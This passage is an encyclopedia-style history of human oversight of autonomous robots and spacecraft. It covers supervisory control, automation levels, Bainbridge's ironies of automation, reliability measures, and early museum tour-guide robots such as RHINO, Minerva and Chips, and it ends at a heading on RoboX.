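# Human-in-the-loop oversight of autonomous robots and spacecraft

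## What keeping a human in the loop means

In human-in-the-loop oversight, a machine acts on its own while a person sets its goals, approves its actions, answers its requests or can take over from it. Robots and spacecraft have worked this way outside the laboratory since the late 1990s. RHINO, one of the first such robots, guided visitors around a museum in Bonn in 1997. In May 1999, NASA's Remote Agent software took control of a spacecraft in flight. Mars rovers, delivery robots and driverless taxis followed. Nearly all of these machines relied on people to choose where they went, monitor them and get them working again when they failed.

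The phrase "human in the loop" comes from control engineering, where a control loop is a cycle of measuring, comparing and correcting. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting and switches the heating on or off. A robot contains many such loops, some running hundreds of times a second and others taking a day. Human oversight is largely a matter of which loops rely on a person, rather than a computer, to compare and correct.

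### Supervisory control and teleoperation

In teleoperation, a person directly controls a robot's movements from a distance. The technique goes back to the nuclear laboratories of the 1940s and 1950s, where Raymond Goertz built mechanical arms for handling radioactive material from behind a shielded wall (Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues, *Telerobotics*, 2016).

The engineers William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan introduced the newer idea of supervisory control in 1967, by analogy with an office in which a supervisor gives general directions and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) give a strict definition in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council. Under it, one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive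 information from it, while the computer itself closes the control loop through its sensors and motors.

Take a robot that has to drive to a door twenty metres down a corridor.

| | Teleoperation | Supervisory control |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | The person picks the door | The person picks the door |
| Sensing | The person finds the door and any obstacles in the camera picture | Software finds the door and any obstacles |
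| Deciding | The person chooses every turn and speed | Software chooses a path and changes it when someone steps in the way |
| Acting | The motors follow the joystick | The motors follow the software |
| The person's work during the drive | Continuous steering | Occasional checks, until the robot arrives or reports a problem |

In both columns, the person sets the goal. A robot under supervisory control can therefore drive without help and still have a human in the loop.

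Suppose the operator types "forward twenty metres" and the computer simply turns the wheels the right number of times. Sheridan and Hennessy count this as supervisory control only in a broader sense, because no information from the corridor corrects the movement. At the console, this can look identical to control that does use such information, and the operator may not learn which one is running until an obstacle, such as a box, is in the way.

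Shared control lies between the two columns. The person steers and the software adjusts the commands, for instance by slowing the robot near a wall. One robot can also offer several levels of autonomy. The household robots in *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* have three settings, which let the user steer with eye movements, pick a landmark and let the robot drive there, or only indicate the food or drink wanted and leave the rest to the robot. Engineers call this design adjustable autonomy because the person or the machine can change the level of autonomy during operation.

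Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the result to plan better. Their simplest example of an override is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the closing door. They also note that one supervisor can serve many machines at once. The number of machines that one person can supervise effectively is called the fan-out.

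### Levels of automation

People in the 1970s tended to speak of a system as either automated or not. To counter that habit, Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, proposed a scale of ten levels. The wording has shifted since. In the form that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) printed in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, it runs roughly like this:

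1. The person takes every decision and action without help from the computer.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer allows a limited time for a veto and then goes ahead.
7. The computer acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
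8. The computer acts, and informs the person on request.
9. The computer acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it.
10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for the cases in this history. If the operator doesn't respond, a robot at level 5 stays where it is, while one at level 6 goes ahead and moves. From level 7 upwards, the person has no say before the robot acts, and the levels differ mainly in what the person learns about the action.

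Scales of this type are still in use. *Towards Informed Autonomy Design* (2026) uses a five-level scale for software assistants in cars and keeps separate levels for approval and veto. Alongside the levels, it lists ten characteristics of a function, including safety risk, urgency and privacy, because a driver may want a different level for each function. Critics complained early on that the 1978 scale gave designers no guidance on which level to choose, but according to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, it was never meant to provide that.

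A single number also doesn't show which parts of a task are automated. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore gave separate levels to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Suppose two robots are heading for the same door. The first maps the corridor, recognises the door and proposes a route, but a person must approve the route and then drive the robot with a joystick. With the second, a person aims the camera and recognises the door in the picture, then the software plans the route and drives. Someone using a single scale might well rate both robots "5". Yet the first robot hits a wall if its operator steers badly, while the second goes to the wrong door if its operator misreads a picture, so they need different operators, screens and training.

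The number also depends on whether choosing the goal counts. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics*, a review of robots that help people through social interaction, codes sensing and acting separately and leaves goals out. It classes one robot as fully autonomous, although people told it to fetch food or clean, because it handled every action in those tasks by itself.

Finally, the level of automation may change with the situation. A nuclear power plant, for example, is more automated in a severe emergency than in a small one. Sheridan and Hennessy note that electronics trigger the emergency systems in an extreme fault, and operators take the follow-up actions. Operators manage milder faults entirely by themselves.

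### Planner, executive and control layer

Many autonomous robots split their software into three layers, and a person can enter at any of them.

The planner turns goals into an ordered set of activities. If somebody asks the corridor robot to photograph door 12 before three o'clock and be back at its charger by four, the planner schedules the robot to leave the charger, drive down the corridor, face the door, take the picture and return. It also checks that there is enough time and battery. Because it plans hours ahead, it can spend seconds or minutes computing.

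The executive carries out the plan in real time. It issues the command to drive, checks that the robot is moving, and reacts if it is not. When a trolley blocks the corridor, the executive may wait half a minute, try the other side, and then hand the problem back to the planner, which makes a new plan from the robot's current position.

The control layer is below these. It runs many times a second, keeping the wheels at the right speed and stopping the robot before it hits an obstacle, without any information about doors or deadlines.

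A person can intervene at the planner by adding or dropping goals, forbidding a corridor, or reviewing and approving the plan before anything moves. At the executive, they can confirm a step, answer a question such as whether this is the right door, skip an activity, or abort it. At the control layer, they can use a joystick or an emergency stop. The lower the layer, the faster the person must respond and the more attention the work takes. Remote assistance for robotaxis stays above the control layer. A distant employee gives advice or permission, while the car controls its own steering and braking.

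Intervening at a low level can also put the software out of sync with the robot. If an operator uses the joystick to drive the robot five metres and free it, the executive may still be waiting for the interrupted activity to finish, and the planner's figures for position, time and battery will be out of date. The software needs a way to update its state and replan before the operator hands back control. Sheridan and Hennessy observe that a layered system largely hides activities at other levels from the operator, which is efficient in normal operation but a serious difficulty in a fault. They recommend that the system show the supervisor only the information a given decision requires, raise an alert when something needs attention, and suggest courses of action or at least show their likely results.

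### What communication delay permits

Intervening from a distance takes time because a picture must reach the operator and a command must travel back. Meanwhile, the machine travels a distance equal to its speed multiplied by the sum of the round-trip delay and the operator's reaction time.

Niemeyer and colleagues report signal delays for three space projects. ROKVISS, a German robot arm outside the International Space Station, had a direct radio link to its ground station and a delay of about 20 milliseconds. ROTEX, a German experiment that flew on the Space Shuttle in 1993, was the first telerobotic system in space and had a round-trip delay of six to seven seconds. For the Mars rovers, the delay is several minutes. ROKVISS and ROTEX were both in Earth orbit, so the three-hundredfold difference between their delays came far more from how the signal was routed and handled than from distance.

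The table below applies such delays to the corridor robot, which moves at half a metre per second. The museum figure is an assumed value for a local radio link. The Mars figure is based on an assumed signal time of ten minutes each way, though the actual time varies between about three and twenty-two minutes with the positions of the planets.

| Setting | Delay | Distance covered before a stop command arrives | Waiting time for a drive in 20 separate moves |
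|---|---|---|---|
| Museum | 0.05 seconds | 2.5 cm | 1 second |
| Earth orbit, direct link | 0.02 seconds | 1 cm | 0.4 seconds |
| Earth orbit, as on ROTEX | 6.5 seconds | 3.25 m | about 2 minutes |
| Mars | 20 minutes | 600 m | 6 hours 40 minutes |

In a museum, the delay hardly matters. An operator can steer the robot, press a stop button or walk over to it, and most of any lag comes from the operator's own reaction time.

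When the delay reaches several seconds, operators can no longer steer continuously. They make a small movement, stop, and wait to see the result, a strategy researchers call move-and-wait. Force feedback, which lets the operator's hand feel the robot's contact forces, also becomes harmful because it arrives too late and makes the operator's movements unstable. ROTEX left out force feedback for this reason, whereas ROKVISS could include it. The ROTEX team gave operators a simulated robot that responded immediately, so they could test a task before sending it to the real robot, which then carried it out using its own sensors. In low orbit, gaps in contact can also cause delays. A satellite without a relay may pass over its ground station for only about ten minutes at a time, and a request for help between passes has to wait for the next one.

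A person on Earth cannot stop a Mars rover that is about to hit a rock. People have to control the rover by planning its movements beforehand or by correcting the next plan afterward. *Task-Level Authoring for Remote Robot Teleoperation* describes this as programming the rovers every day for a full day of autonomy.

Supervisory control was originally a response to communication delay, but Sheridan notes in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that it also helped when there was no delay, since a robot about to collide or drop something may have to react faster than any distant person can.

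Designers must decide what a machine does while it waits for help. A floor robot can usually just stop, but a spacecraft cannot, so engineers give it a safe mode, a minimal, stable state that it enters after a fault. Typically the spacecraft turns its solar panels to the Sun, switches off its instruments, points an antenna towards Earth and waits for instructions. Safe mode gives operators hours or days to deal with a problem that would otherwise need an answer within seconds, but it interrupts the spacecraft's work. Some operations cannot be interrupted this way. A probe that shuts down its activities while braking into orbit around a planet will fly past it, so mission teams program the probe to continue through faults during that phase.

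### Bainbridge's ironies

Where no such pause is possible, the person has to take over quickly. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why this is so much harder than designers expected. She wrote about chemical plants and power stations, with some examples from aircraft. The designer she describes regards the operator as unreliable and would like to remove him. This designer automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that proved too hard to automate, mainly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

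She first argues that manual skills fade without use, especially timing and the sense of how hard to push, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner when he takes over. Knowledge of the process also fades without use. And an emergency demands more than average skill, because something has already gone wrong.

A human monitor also needs to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge mentions that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A monitor who must act immediately has had no such preparation and decides on minimal information.

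Studies of vigilance had also found that even highly motivated people can watch a source for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. Alarms can monitor the source instead, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. Making operators write down readings does not solve this, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control may even hide a developing fault. If a robot's wheel begins to drag, the robot will still drive straight for as long as the control layer can send that wheel more power, and the first visible sign of trouble may be a dead motor. Bainbridge advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously."

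She thought the deepest difficulty was that the operator must judge whether the computer is doing the job properly, even though the computer has the job because it performs better than he does. He cannot check its decisions in real time. At best, he can judge whether they look acceptable.

She recommended a period of hands-on control in each shift or, failing that, regular practice on a simulator. Because nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she also recommended training in general strategies. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she argued, the system should shut itself down. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, the response must be automatic, and if engineers cannot build a reliable one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. She added that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest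 investment in training.

The paper is short and reports no new experiment; its argument is based on earlier studies of vigilance and plant operators. How far that argument applies to robots depends on how fast a failure develops and whether the machine can stop. A museum robot that halts when it cannot determine what to do next gives its attendant minutes to think. Mars rover operators stay in practice because they write a new plan every working day instead of watching for rare events. A test driver in a self-driving car is in the position Bainbridge described, with long uneventful hours, a second or two to react, and a vehicle that may not be able to stop safely where it is.

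Sheridan and Hennessy stress that operators act on how trustworthy a system seems to them, which may differ from how trustworthy it is. Operators who trust a system too little waste time checking it or do the work themselves. Operators can also trust a system too much. Sheridan and Hennessy cite a 1982 experiment in which fairly inexperienced operators handed a task to a computer despite ready evidence that they did it better and faster themselves. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies Bainbridge's point to the specialists who design for operators. These specialists treat variation in human performance as a liability to remove, although their own procedures and training would rarely work without people who adapt them.

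### Counting failures and interventions

Engineers express reliability as mean time between failures (MTBF), the operating time divided by the number of failures in that time. A robot that runs for 200 hours and fails ten times has an MTBF of 20 hours. Availability is the share of time in which the machine is fit for use:

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + mean repair time)

If a robot runs for an average of 20 hours between failures and takes an average of two hours to get going again, its availability is 20 / (20 + 2), or 91 percent. A second robot fails every five hours, but an attendant restarts it within five minutes, so its availability is 5 / (5 + 0.083), or about 98 percent. The second robot fails four times as often but is available for more of the time because someone is there to restart it. Repair time in this formula includes the wait until someone notices the failure and arrives,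 so distance and staffing affect availability as much as the quality of the tools.

A task that allows no interruption requires the robot to run without failure for its full length t. If failures arrive at random at a steady rate, the probability of this is e^(−t/MTBF). Over an eight-hour day, that is 67 percent for the first robot and only 20 percent for the second. A short trial without failures is weak evidence of reliability, because a robot with an MTBF of just 10 hours would still run for 30 hours without failure about one time in twenty.

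Failures and interventions are separate counts. The executive may recover from a failure before anyone notices, and a person may step in to move a chair even though nothing has broken. Developers also choose among several measures of how much help a robot needs, and which robot looks best can depend on the measure. Here are three imaginary delivery robots, each working for ten hours on the same 360-metre route.

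| | Robot A | Robot B | Robot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance driven | 36 km | 7.2 km | 18 km |
| Interventions | 12 | 6 | 9 |
| Distance per intervention | **3.0 km** | 1.2 km | 2.0 km |
| Interventions per hour | 1.2 | **0.6** | 0.9 |
| Deliveries completed | 80 of 100 | 18 of 20 | 48 of 50 |
| Success rate | 80% | 90% | **96%** |

Each robot comes first on one measure. Distance per intervention equals average speed divided by interventions per hour, so it favours robot A, which is fast but calls for its attendant twice as often as B. Robot B needs the fewest interventions per hour, partly because it does so little in that time. Success rate does not account for help. C may have finished some of its 48 deliveries only because someone freed it on the way, and A may have turned back from blocked corridors without calling anybody, which would reduce its completed deliveries without adding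 interventions.

None of the three figures accounts for the difficulty of the route or the attendant's temperament. A nervous attendant who grabs the joystick at every wobble will make a good robot score poorly.

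## Museum robots that took requests from visitors and the web, 1995–1998

### Xavier, an office robot on the web

From December 1995, an office robot called Xavier drove around a building at Carnegie Mellon University almost every day, running errands for people on the web. Graduate students had built it in 1993, and the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's project page *Xavier* describes it as the first autonomous mobile robot that people could command from the web. A user chose one of several fixed destinations and a joke for the robot to tell there, then followed the trip through camera images.

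Other early web robots gave their users more direct control. Mercury, a robot arm that went online in 1994, let people dig up objects buried in sand, but only one person could use it at a time. Users of KhepOnTheWeb, a table-top robot, steered it through a maze themselves. Both robots were teleoperated, whereas Xavier's users had supervisory control. Supervisory control suited the web, where pictures could arrive many seconds apart and users were untrained. *Beyond Webcams* (Goldberg and Siegwart, 2001) collects accounts of all three projects.

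*A Layered Architecture for Office Delivery Robots* (Simmons, Goodwin and colleagues, 1997) describes Xavier's software as separate layers for obstacle avoidance, navigation, path planning and task scheduling. The layers ran constantly as separate processes, so the robot could keep avoiding obstacles while a higher layer revised the route. Because the sensors were noisy, the navigation software assigned probabilities to the robot's possible positions instead of assuming a single one.

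By July 1996 Xavier had travelled more than 75 kilometres for over 1,800 web requests, or about 42 metres per request. *Lessons Learned from Xavier* (Simmons, Lopez Fernandez and colleagues, 2000) gives four-year totals of 240 kilometres and nearly 40,000 requests, or only 6 metres per request. The later total counts all requests received, while the earlier one counts only those the robot drove for, which may explain much of the difference. Xavier also drove less over time, from about 10 kilometres a month at first to 3 or 4 later. These figures don't show how often somebody had to free or restart the robot.

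The team had set up the experiment to test a new navigation algorithm. Simmons and colleagues judged it very successful and wrote recommendations for others who wanted to put mobile robots on the web. One advantage for the researchers was getting thousands of errands that they had not picked themselves.

### RHINO in the Deutsches Museum Bonn

The group behind RHINO, from the universities of Bonn and Aachen and Carnegie Mellon, had also started in offices, where the corridors stayed the same, sensors could detect the obstacles and people cooperated. In 1997 it took the robot to the Deutsches Museum Bonn for six days. *A Guide to the Internet Tourguide Interface*, the University of Bonn's page for web users, lists two runs, from 29 May to 1 June and from 1 to 2 July.

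RHINO weighed 300 pounds (about 136 kilograms) and drove at up to 80 centimetres per second, roughly walking pace. Burgard, Cremers and colleagues (1999), in *Experiences with an interactive museum tour-guide robot*, describe how people and software shared the decisions:

| Decision | Who or what made it |
|---|---|
| Which exhibits to visit | Visitors at the robot's buttons, or web users |
| In what order | GOLOG, the planner |
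| Which steps each visit involved, and what to do if nobody answered | GOLEX, the executive |
| Which path to take | The motion planner, which revised it as the map changed |
| Speed and direction | Collision avoidance, four times a second |

#### Visitors and web users

Visitors pressed one of four coloured buttons beside the screen to choose a tour or hear a short explanation of the robot. At each exhibit, RHINO played a brief recording and then let visitors choose to hear more or move on. If nobody pressed a button within five seconds, it switched to the shorter version of the tour. This timeout is close to level 6 on the ten-level scale of automation.

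Burgard, Cremers and colleagues reported in *The Interactive Museum Tour-Guide Robot* (1998) that people often pressed nothing. Many visitors did not realise until about the third exhibit that they had a choice. At the first stops, then, the time-out probably determined a good share of the choices that the design had left to people.

Web users could direct the robot only while it was in its "internet control mode". They clicked on exhibits on a map of the museum, and could type in a name to find their request in the queue. At times more than 100 requests from different people were pending. The software merged requests for the same exhibit and visited it once for everybody, so the queue could never grow longer than the list of 13 exhibits and 36 additional viewpoints. Merging made it workable for a crowd to direct a single robot, the reverse of fan-out. One of the most popular stops was "the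 crew", open only to web users, where the robot's camera faced the team's computers and occasionally team members.

One evening, after the museum had closed, the team held an "Internet night" for web users, some of whom doubted that a real robot was involved. Their web pages loaded a new picture every 15 seconds by default. RHINO usually drove close to its top speed in the empty building. At top speed it covered 12 metres between pictures, so users mostly saw the exhibits where it had stopped. The team lowered the top speed to 30 centimetres per second, or 4.5 metres per picture, so that users could also see the robot on its way.

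#### GOLOG and GOLEX

GOLOG is a programming language based on formal logic. The programmer describes what each action requires and what it changes, and a built-in theorem prover finds a sequence of actions that provably fulfils the request. RHINO's program for web tours was a few lines long. While requests were pending, it made the robot drive to a requested exhibit and explain it, then return to its parking position after the last one.

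The GOLOG language could not take account of events that happened after a program had started, and it assumed that every action would succeed. Its actions, such as "drive to exhibit 5", were also much coarser than the commands that the motors, cameras and loudspeakers needed. The team wrote GOLEX to fill these gaps. GOLEX broke each action into commands, checked their execution, chose a recovery when something failed, and called GOLOG again when the plan needed to change.

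Burgard and colleagues give an example in which RHINO is waiting in its parking position and receives requests for exhibits 1 and 12:

1. GOLOG produces a plan: drive to exhibit 1, explain it, drive to exhibit 12, explain it, return to the parking position.
2. GOLEX begins the first drive. It points the cameras at exhibit 1, sounds the horn, plays the James Bond theme and sends the destination to the motion planner. On arrival it turns the robot to face the exhibit.
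3. While RHINO is explaining exhibit 1, somebody requests exhibit 5.
4. When the explanation ends, GOLEX updates the schedule and calls GOLOG's planner.
5. Exhibit 5 is closer than exhibit 12, so the new plan goes to 5 first, then to 12, then back to the parking position.

No member of staff approves the change, and the person who asked for exhibit 12 waits longer. The planner ordered the stops to keep the driving distance short, which may be unfair to someone who wants a distant exhibit while new requests keep coming in for nearer ones. In the published excerpt of the GOLEX program, GOLEX updates the schedule after an explanation but not during a drive, so a request that arrives while the robot is driving has to wait until the robot has reached the next exhibit and explained it.

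#### Collision avoidance

The motion planner searched the map for the best path to the next exhibit, and usually needed less than a second to find a new one when stools or people blocked a passage. Separate collision avoidance software controlled the wheels. Every quarter of a second, it worked out which combinations of forward speed and turning speed the motors could reach in the next quarter-second, and discarded those that would inevitably end in a collision. It then chose the remaining combination that best balanced speed, free space ahead and progress towards the goal. A request from a visitor or a plan from GOLOG could influence this choice only through the goal, so neither could order the robot to drive into something.

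Glass cases in the museum were nearly undetectable to the robot's lasers, infrared sensors and even sonar, and some exhibits stood on metal plates below its lowest sensor. A member of the team therefore spent a week drawing a map of the museum by hand. The software used this map and the robot's estimated position to calculate the distances the sensors would have measured if they could detect the hidden obstacles, and treated these distances like real readings. The team used the same method to keep the robot inside its permitted area, drawing imaginary obstacles along the edge to block it from a staircase and other hazards.

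The fence was only as reliable as the position estimate. During the museum run, the software calculated these distances from the robot's single most likely position. The team later added a more cautious rule that considers every position the robot might be in and picks a distance that is 99 percent likely to be shorter than the true one. This helps when the robot's position is uncertain, but it would not help if the software assigned nearly all the probability to wrong positions, leaving less than 1 percent for the true one.

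The safety-critical programs ran on board, while task control ran on stationary computers connected by radio. A break in the radio link could delay the next instruction without switching off collision avoidance.

### Visitors who tried to break the system

RHINO reacted in a fixed sequence to people in its way. It slowed down and sounded its horn, then tried to drive around them. If the way stayed blocked for a few seconds, it turned and took a different route to the exhibit. Most people moved when they heard the horn, but some enjoyed it so much that they stepped in front of the robot again to set it off.

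Some visitors set out to defeat the robot. They blocked its path for long periods or tried to force it out of its permitted area towards the staircase. Groups also lined up in front of it so that they looked like a wall to its sensors. This last trick would probably have worked on a standard localization program, which assumes that nothing in the building changes except the robot's position. Such a program would gradually shift its estimate of the robot's position to a wall somewhere else.

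RHINO's program therefore used the readings that made its position estimate more certain and discarded nearly all the others. In the team's comparison, the standard method would have frequently lost the robot's position in large crowds. But once the robot was thoroughly lost, correct readings also contradicted its estimate, so the program could keep discarding the data it needed to recover. As a partial remedy, the team let a few randomly chosen readings through.

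None of the visitors' attempts succeeded, "luckily," as Burgard and colleagues put it. They concluded that the safety of such a robot must not depend on how its users behave. This substantially restricts human oversight. The people in RHINO's loop could choose its goals, but the designers could not count on any of them to keep the robot safe, and some were working against it.

### The six-day record

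RHINO operated for 47 hours and drove 18.6 kilometres. It guided more than 2,000 visitors in the museum. The table of results lists another 2,060 guided on the web, but the text of the 1998 paper gives "over 600". The robot fulfilled all but six of 2,400 requests, a success rate of 99.75 percent. It also had six collisions, all at low speed and without damage.

| | Count | Rate per hour | Rate per kilometre | Average gap |
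|---|---|---|---|---|
| All collisions | 6 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 7.8 hours or 3.1 km |
| Collisions caused by software | 1 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 47 hours or 18.6 km |

The hourly rates include the time RHINO spent standing at exhibits. Its average speed while moving was 36.6 centimetres per second, so the 18.6 kilometres took about 14 hours of driving, with a collision about every 2.4 hours. That rate would be worrying for a robot that spends its day among children if the impacts had been harder.

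Burgard and colleagues attribute only one collision to a software failure, in which the localization program did not compute the robot's position accurately enough. They know of just one occasion in the six days when the position error exceeded the robot's 30-centimetre safety margin, and it followed a partial loss of sensing. In a check at 118 random places, the error was always below 15 centimetres.

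The other five collisions came from hardware failures and from obstacles missing from the hand-drawn map. The hardware failures usually happened because the team had neglected to change the batteries in time. The papers do not give the number of collisions from each cause, but most of the five resulted from something a person forgot or left out. Five of the six unfulfilled requests arrived during scheduled battery changes.

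People around the robot made these mistakes, but its design left it vulnerable to them. RHINO depended on somebody remembering its batteries. Bainbridge's advice on automatic shutdown applies here, since a museum robot can simply stop when its battery runs low. Missing obstacles are harder to deal with. RHINO needed the map because its sensors could not detect some objects, so it could not tell on its own when one of those objects was missing from the map. The team corrected the omissions after the robot had run into the objects.

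The success rate is a poor measure of how much help RHINO needed. Burgard and colleagues report no significant downtime, meaning no interruption of more than an hour, but they do not count shorter stops or interventions.

### Minerva at the Smithsonian

In 1998 members of the same group installed a second-generation guide, Minerva, in the Smithsonian's National Museum of American History in Washington. It shared many of RHINO's navigation programs, and most of the changes addressed problems encountered in Bonn.

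RHINO had located itself with sensors that a crowd could block. Minerva also learned a map of the ceiling, which visitors can't easily block from view, and used it to find its position. New mapping software replaced most of the week of drawing maps by hand. Someone drove the robot through the building with a joystick while it recorded sensor data, and the software built the map from the recording. People still had to add the invisible obstacles, but the team estimated that the new techniques cut installation time by more than a factor of ten.

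The team also redesigned how the robot interacted with people, since visitors in Bonn had cared more about RHINO's reactions than about its navigation. Minerva had a face and a small program that switched it between "moods", and it learned by trial and error which behaviour attracted people best. Web users could now watch and command the robot from one page, whereas RHINO's interface had needed several windows. They could send it to any point in the environment instead of picking from a list of exhibits, though the software still did the driving.

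Minerva covered more than 44 kilometres in two weeks, at speeds of up to 163 centimetres per second, in a museum that was not modified for it (Thrun, Beetz and colleagues, 2000, *Probabilistic Algorithms and the Interactive Museum Tour-Guide Robot Minerva*). That is 2.4 times RHINO's distance and twice its top speed. With the same brakes, doubling a robot's speed quadruples its stopping distance, so Minerva had to detect people and obstacles much earlier.

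### Help on site and the limits of a short trial

In Bonn the developers were also the operating staff. They drew and corrected the map, changed the batteries, adjusted the top speed and spent hours watching the robot, RHINO. They often set it down somewhere in the museum and left it to work out its own position. They could take over the driving through "commander", its program for monitoring and teleoperation, but the published results do not show how often they did.

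Six days were enough to test the robot's localization and its fence well. Both kept working among thousands of people, many of them determined to confuse the robot, which was a harder test than most laboratories could have arranged.

The evidence on rare failures is much weaker. If collisions happen at random and at a steady rate, six in 47 hours are compatible with a true average of between one every 3.6 hours and one every 21 hours (a 95 percent interval). For the single software collision, the range is from one every 8 hours or so to one every 1,900 or so. Even these ranges overstate the precision of the data, because the rate changed as the team repaired the map.

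A week or two was also too short to show how parts wear out, or whether visitors would still follow the robot once it was no longer a novelty. The museum's director credited RHINO with raising attendance by at least 50 percent, but the event lasted six days and had its own website.

Burgard and colleagues concluded that the time had come for commercial service robots. Their results support the technical part of this claim, that a robot could find its way through a dense crowd in an unmodified building. But commercial use also depended on whether a museum's own staff could keep such a robot running without the software's developers. Testing this required deployments lasting months, which began with Chips in Pittsburgh and continued with RoboX in Switzerland.

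## Museum and exhibition robots left to run for months, 1998–2003

In May 1998 a robot guide called Sage, later renamed Chips, began work in Dinosaur Hall at the Carnegie Museum of Natural History in Pittsburgh, where it stayed for almost four years. RHINO and Minerva ran for a week or two with their developers beside them, but no laboratory could spare a team for four years, so the people nearest to Chips were guards, guides and visitors. Someone still had to find out when the robot had failed and get it going again, and how well that worked depended on what the robot could report and what untrained people did to it.

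### Chips, Sweetlips, Joe and Adam

Illah Nourbakhsh's group at Carnegie Mellon University, which built Chips, ruled out constant human supervision from the start. The robot could need occasional help but had to ask for it explicitly, as Nourbakhsh explains in Arras and Burgard's collection of workshop papers, *Robots in Exhibitions* (2002). In May 1999 the group added Sweetlips, which guided visitors through the same museum's wildlife dioramas, and in July it added Joe Historybot at the city's Heinz History Center. These three robots drove more than 840 kilometres in over 2,500 robot-days. The fourth and last robot in the series was Adam.

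*An Affective Mobile Robot Educator with a Full-time Job*, by Nourbakhsh, Bobenage and Grange, describes a navigation system that relied only on colour vision and odometry, which estimates a robot's position by counting the turns of its wheels. Small errors in odometry add up, so Chips corrected its estimate by sighting brightly coloured paper landmarks that the group had added at the ends of three of the robot's four hallways. The group also kept all the robots except Adam to fixed one-way routes, which simplified path planning and the search for landmarks.

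The collision avoidance software was also simple. It steered around obstacles using only the latest sonar readings, without a map, and never let the robot stray far from its route. Sonar is inaccurate at close range, so a robot sometimes got stuck beside a wall. This happened less than once a week, and the group accepted it as a consequence of cautious movement.

Chips also recharged itself. It used a three-dimensional marker aligned with the wall socket to position itself to within 1.5 millimetres, and took less than three minutes to cross the last four metres and plug in.

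At first, Chips stopped and sent an e-mail that set off a pager as soon as its software detected a failure. The group then added a simple routine that checked the result of each task and, if the task had failed, reset the device concerned and tried again. If the battery voltage did not rise after docking, for example, the robot backed out into the hallway and tried to dock again. The same program usually worked the second time because conditions in the hall always differed slightly. The group extended the method to cameras, DVD players, wheel sensors and the emergency stop, and Nourbakhsh was surprised by how much it reduced the failure rate.

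### Why an absent supervisor needs failures reported

The Pittsburgh robots reached a mean time between failures of 72 to 216 hours, or three to nine days if the count includes nights on the charger. Raising it further took great effort because the remaining failures, such as a failed tyre and a failed light bulb, had little in common. After the first two years, the robots could detect nearly every failure themselves.

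For a supervisor who is somewhere else, this matters more than a higher MTBF. Take two imaginary robots:

| | Robot that reports its failures | Robot that fails silently |
|---|---|---|
| MTBF | 72 hours | 216 hours |
| Time until someone notices and repairs it | 1 hour | 24 hours |
| Availability | 98.6% | 90% |

The silent robot fails a third as often but spends about seven times as much time out of service. Staff also have to keep checking it, and on an hourly round they would look at it about 216 times for every failure they found. Bainbridge thought people could not keep up this sort of watching. When a robot reports its own failures, the supervisor's work depends on the number of failures instead of the number of hours.

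A failure that nobody notices can also do harm while it lasts. Museomobil, a robot that followed a wire along the floor, toured exhibitions in Zurich, Krems, Dortmund and Barcelona between 2000 and 2002. Its designer, Sjur Vestli, reports in Arras and Burgard's collection that several stops on the route shared the same signal, so the software had to keep count. If it lost count, the robot would explain the wrong exhibits for up to a full lap. Nobody ever complained of this, but Vestli concedes it may have happened unnoticed. A sister robot at a Siemens exhibition in Zurich did occasionally make this mistake. After the first Museomobil exhibition, the museum said the robot's recent behaviour had been "not very good", although nobody there had called for service. An inspection found damaged bearings.

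Self-detection is also limited to the faults that a robot's programmers thought to test for. "Nearly every failure" is the developers' own judgement, and their records would not include any fault that neither the robot nor anyone else noticed.

### Handing the robot over to staff

Museomobil required little of museum staff. Employees laid the guide wire themselves, guards changed the battery once a day, and the only control was a hidden on/off switch. Thirty seconds after someone switched it on, the robot centred itself over the wire and drove off. Vestli estimates that it covered 677 kilometres, with no reports of a fundamental fault in its control software.

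HERMES, a far more complex humanoid from the Bundeswehr University in Munich, spent more than six months at a computer museum in Paderborn from October 2001. Its builders, Rainer Bischoff and Volker Graefe, had expected to make the six-hour drive to Paderborn repeatedly. Before the handover, they realised that nobody had written down how to switch the robot on, charge it or start its main program, so they wrote a manual. The museum staff almost never opened it, yet they did not once call for advice after the initial setup. The robot had three major failures, in a motor controller, a drive motor and an audio amplifier, all commercial parts that were easy to replace. This is a good record for a laboratory prototype, but presenters were normally with HERMES when it performed, so it is weaker evidence of how well a robot can run unattended than the Pittsburgh record is.

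Some staff duties could not be eliminated through design. At the Museum for Communication in Berlin, where three robots had been greeting and guiding visitors since March 2000, people pressed the emergency stop buttons for fun. Safety rules required a member of staff to come and release the button with a key, even when nothing was wrong with the robot.

The Carnegie Mellon group later treated this work by staff as a design problem. *The Design of a Highly Reliable Robot for Unmediated Museum Interaction* (Nourbakhsh, Hamner and colleagues, 2005) describes a robot that staff could easily return to service, and reports its early use at five American museums. *Long-Term Human-Robot Interaction* (Stubbs, Bernstein and colleagues, 2005) examines museum employees in charge of the Personal Exploration Rover. One critical factor was how the employees experienced the robot's successes and failures,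 rather than how they understood its capabilities.

### RoboX at Expo.02

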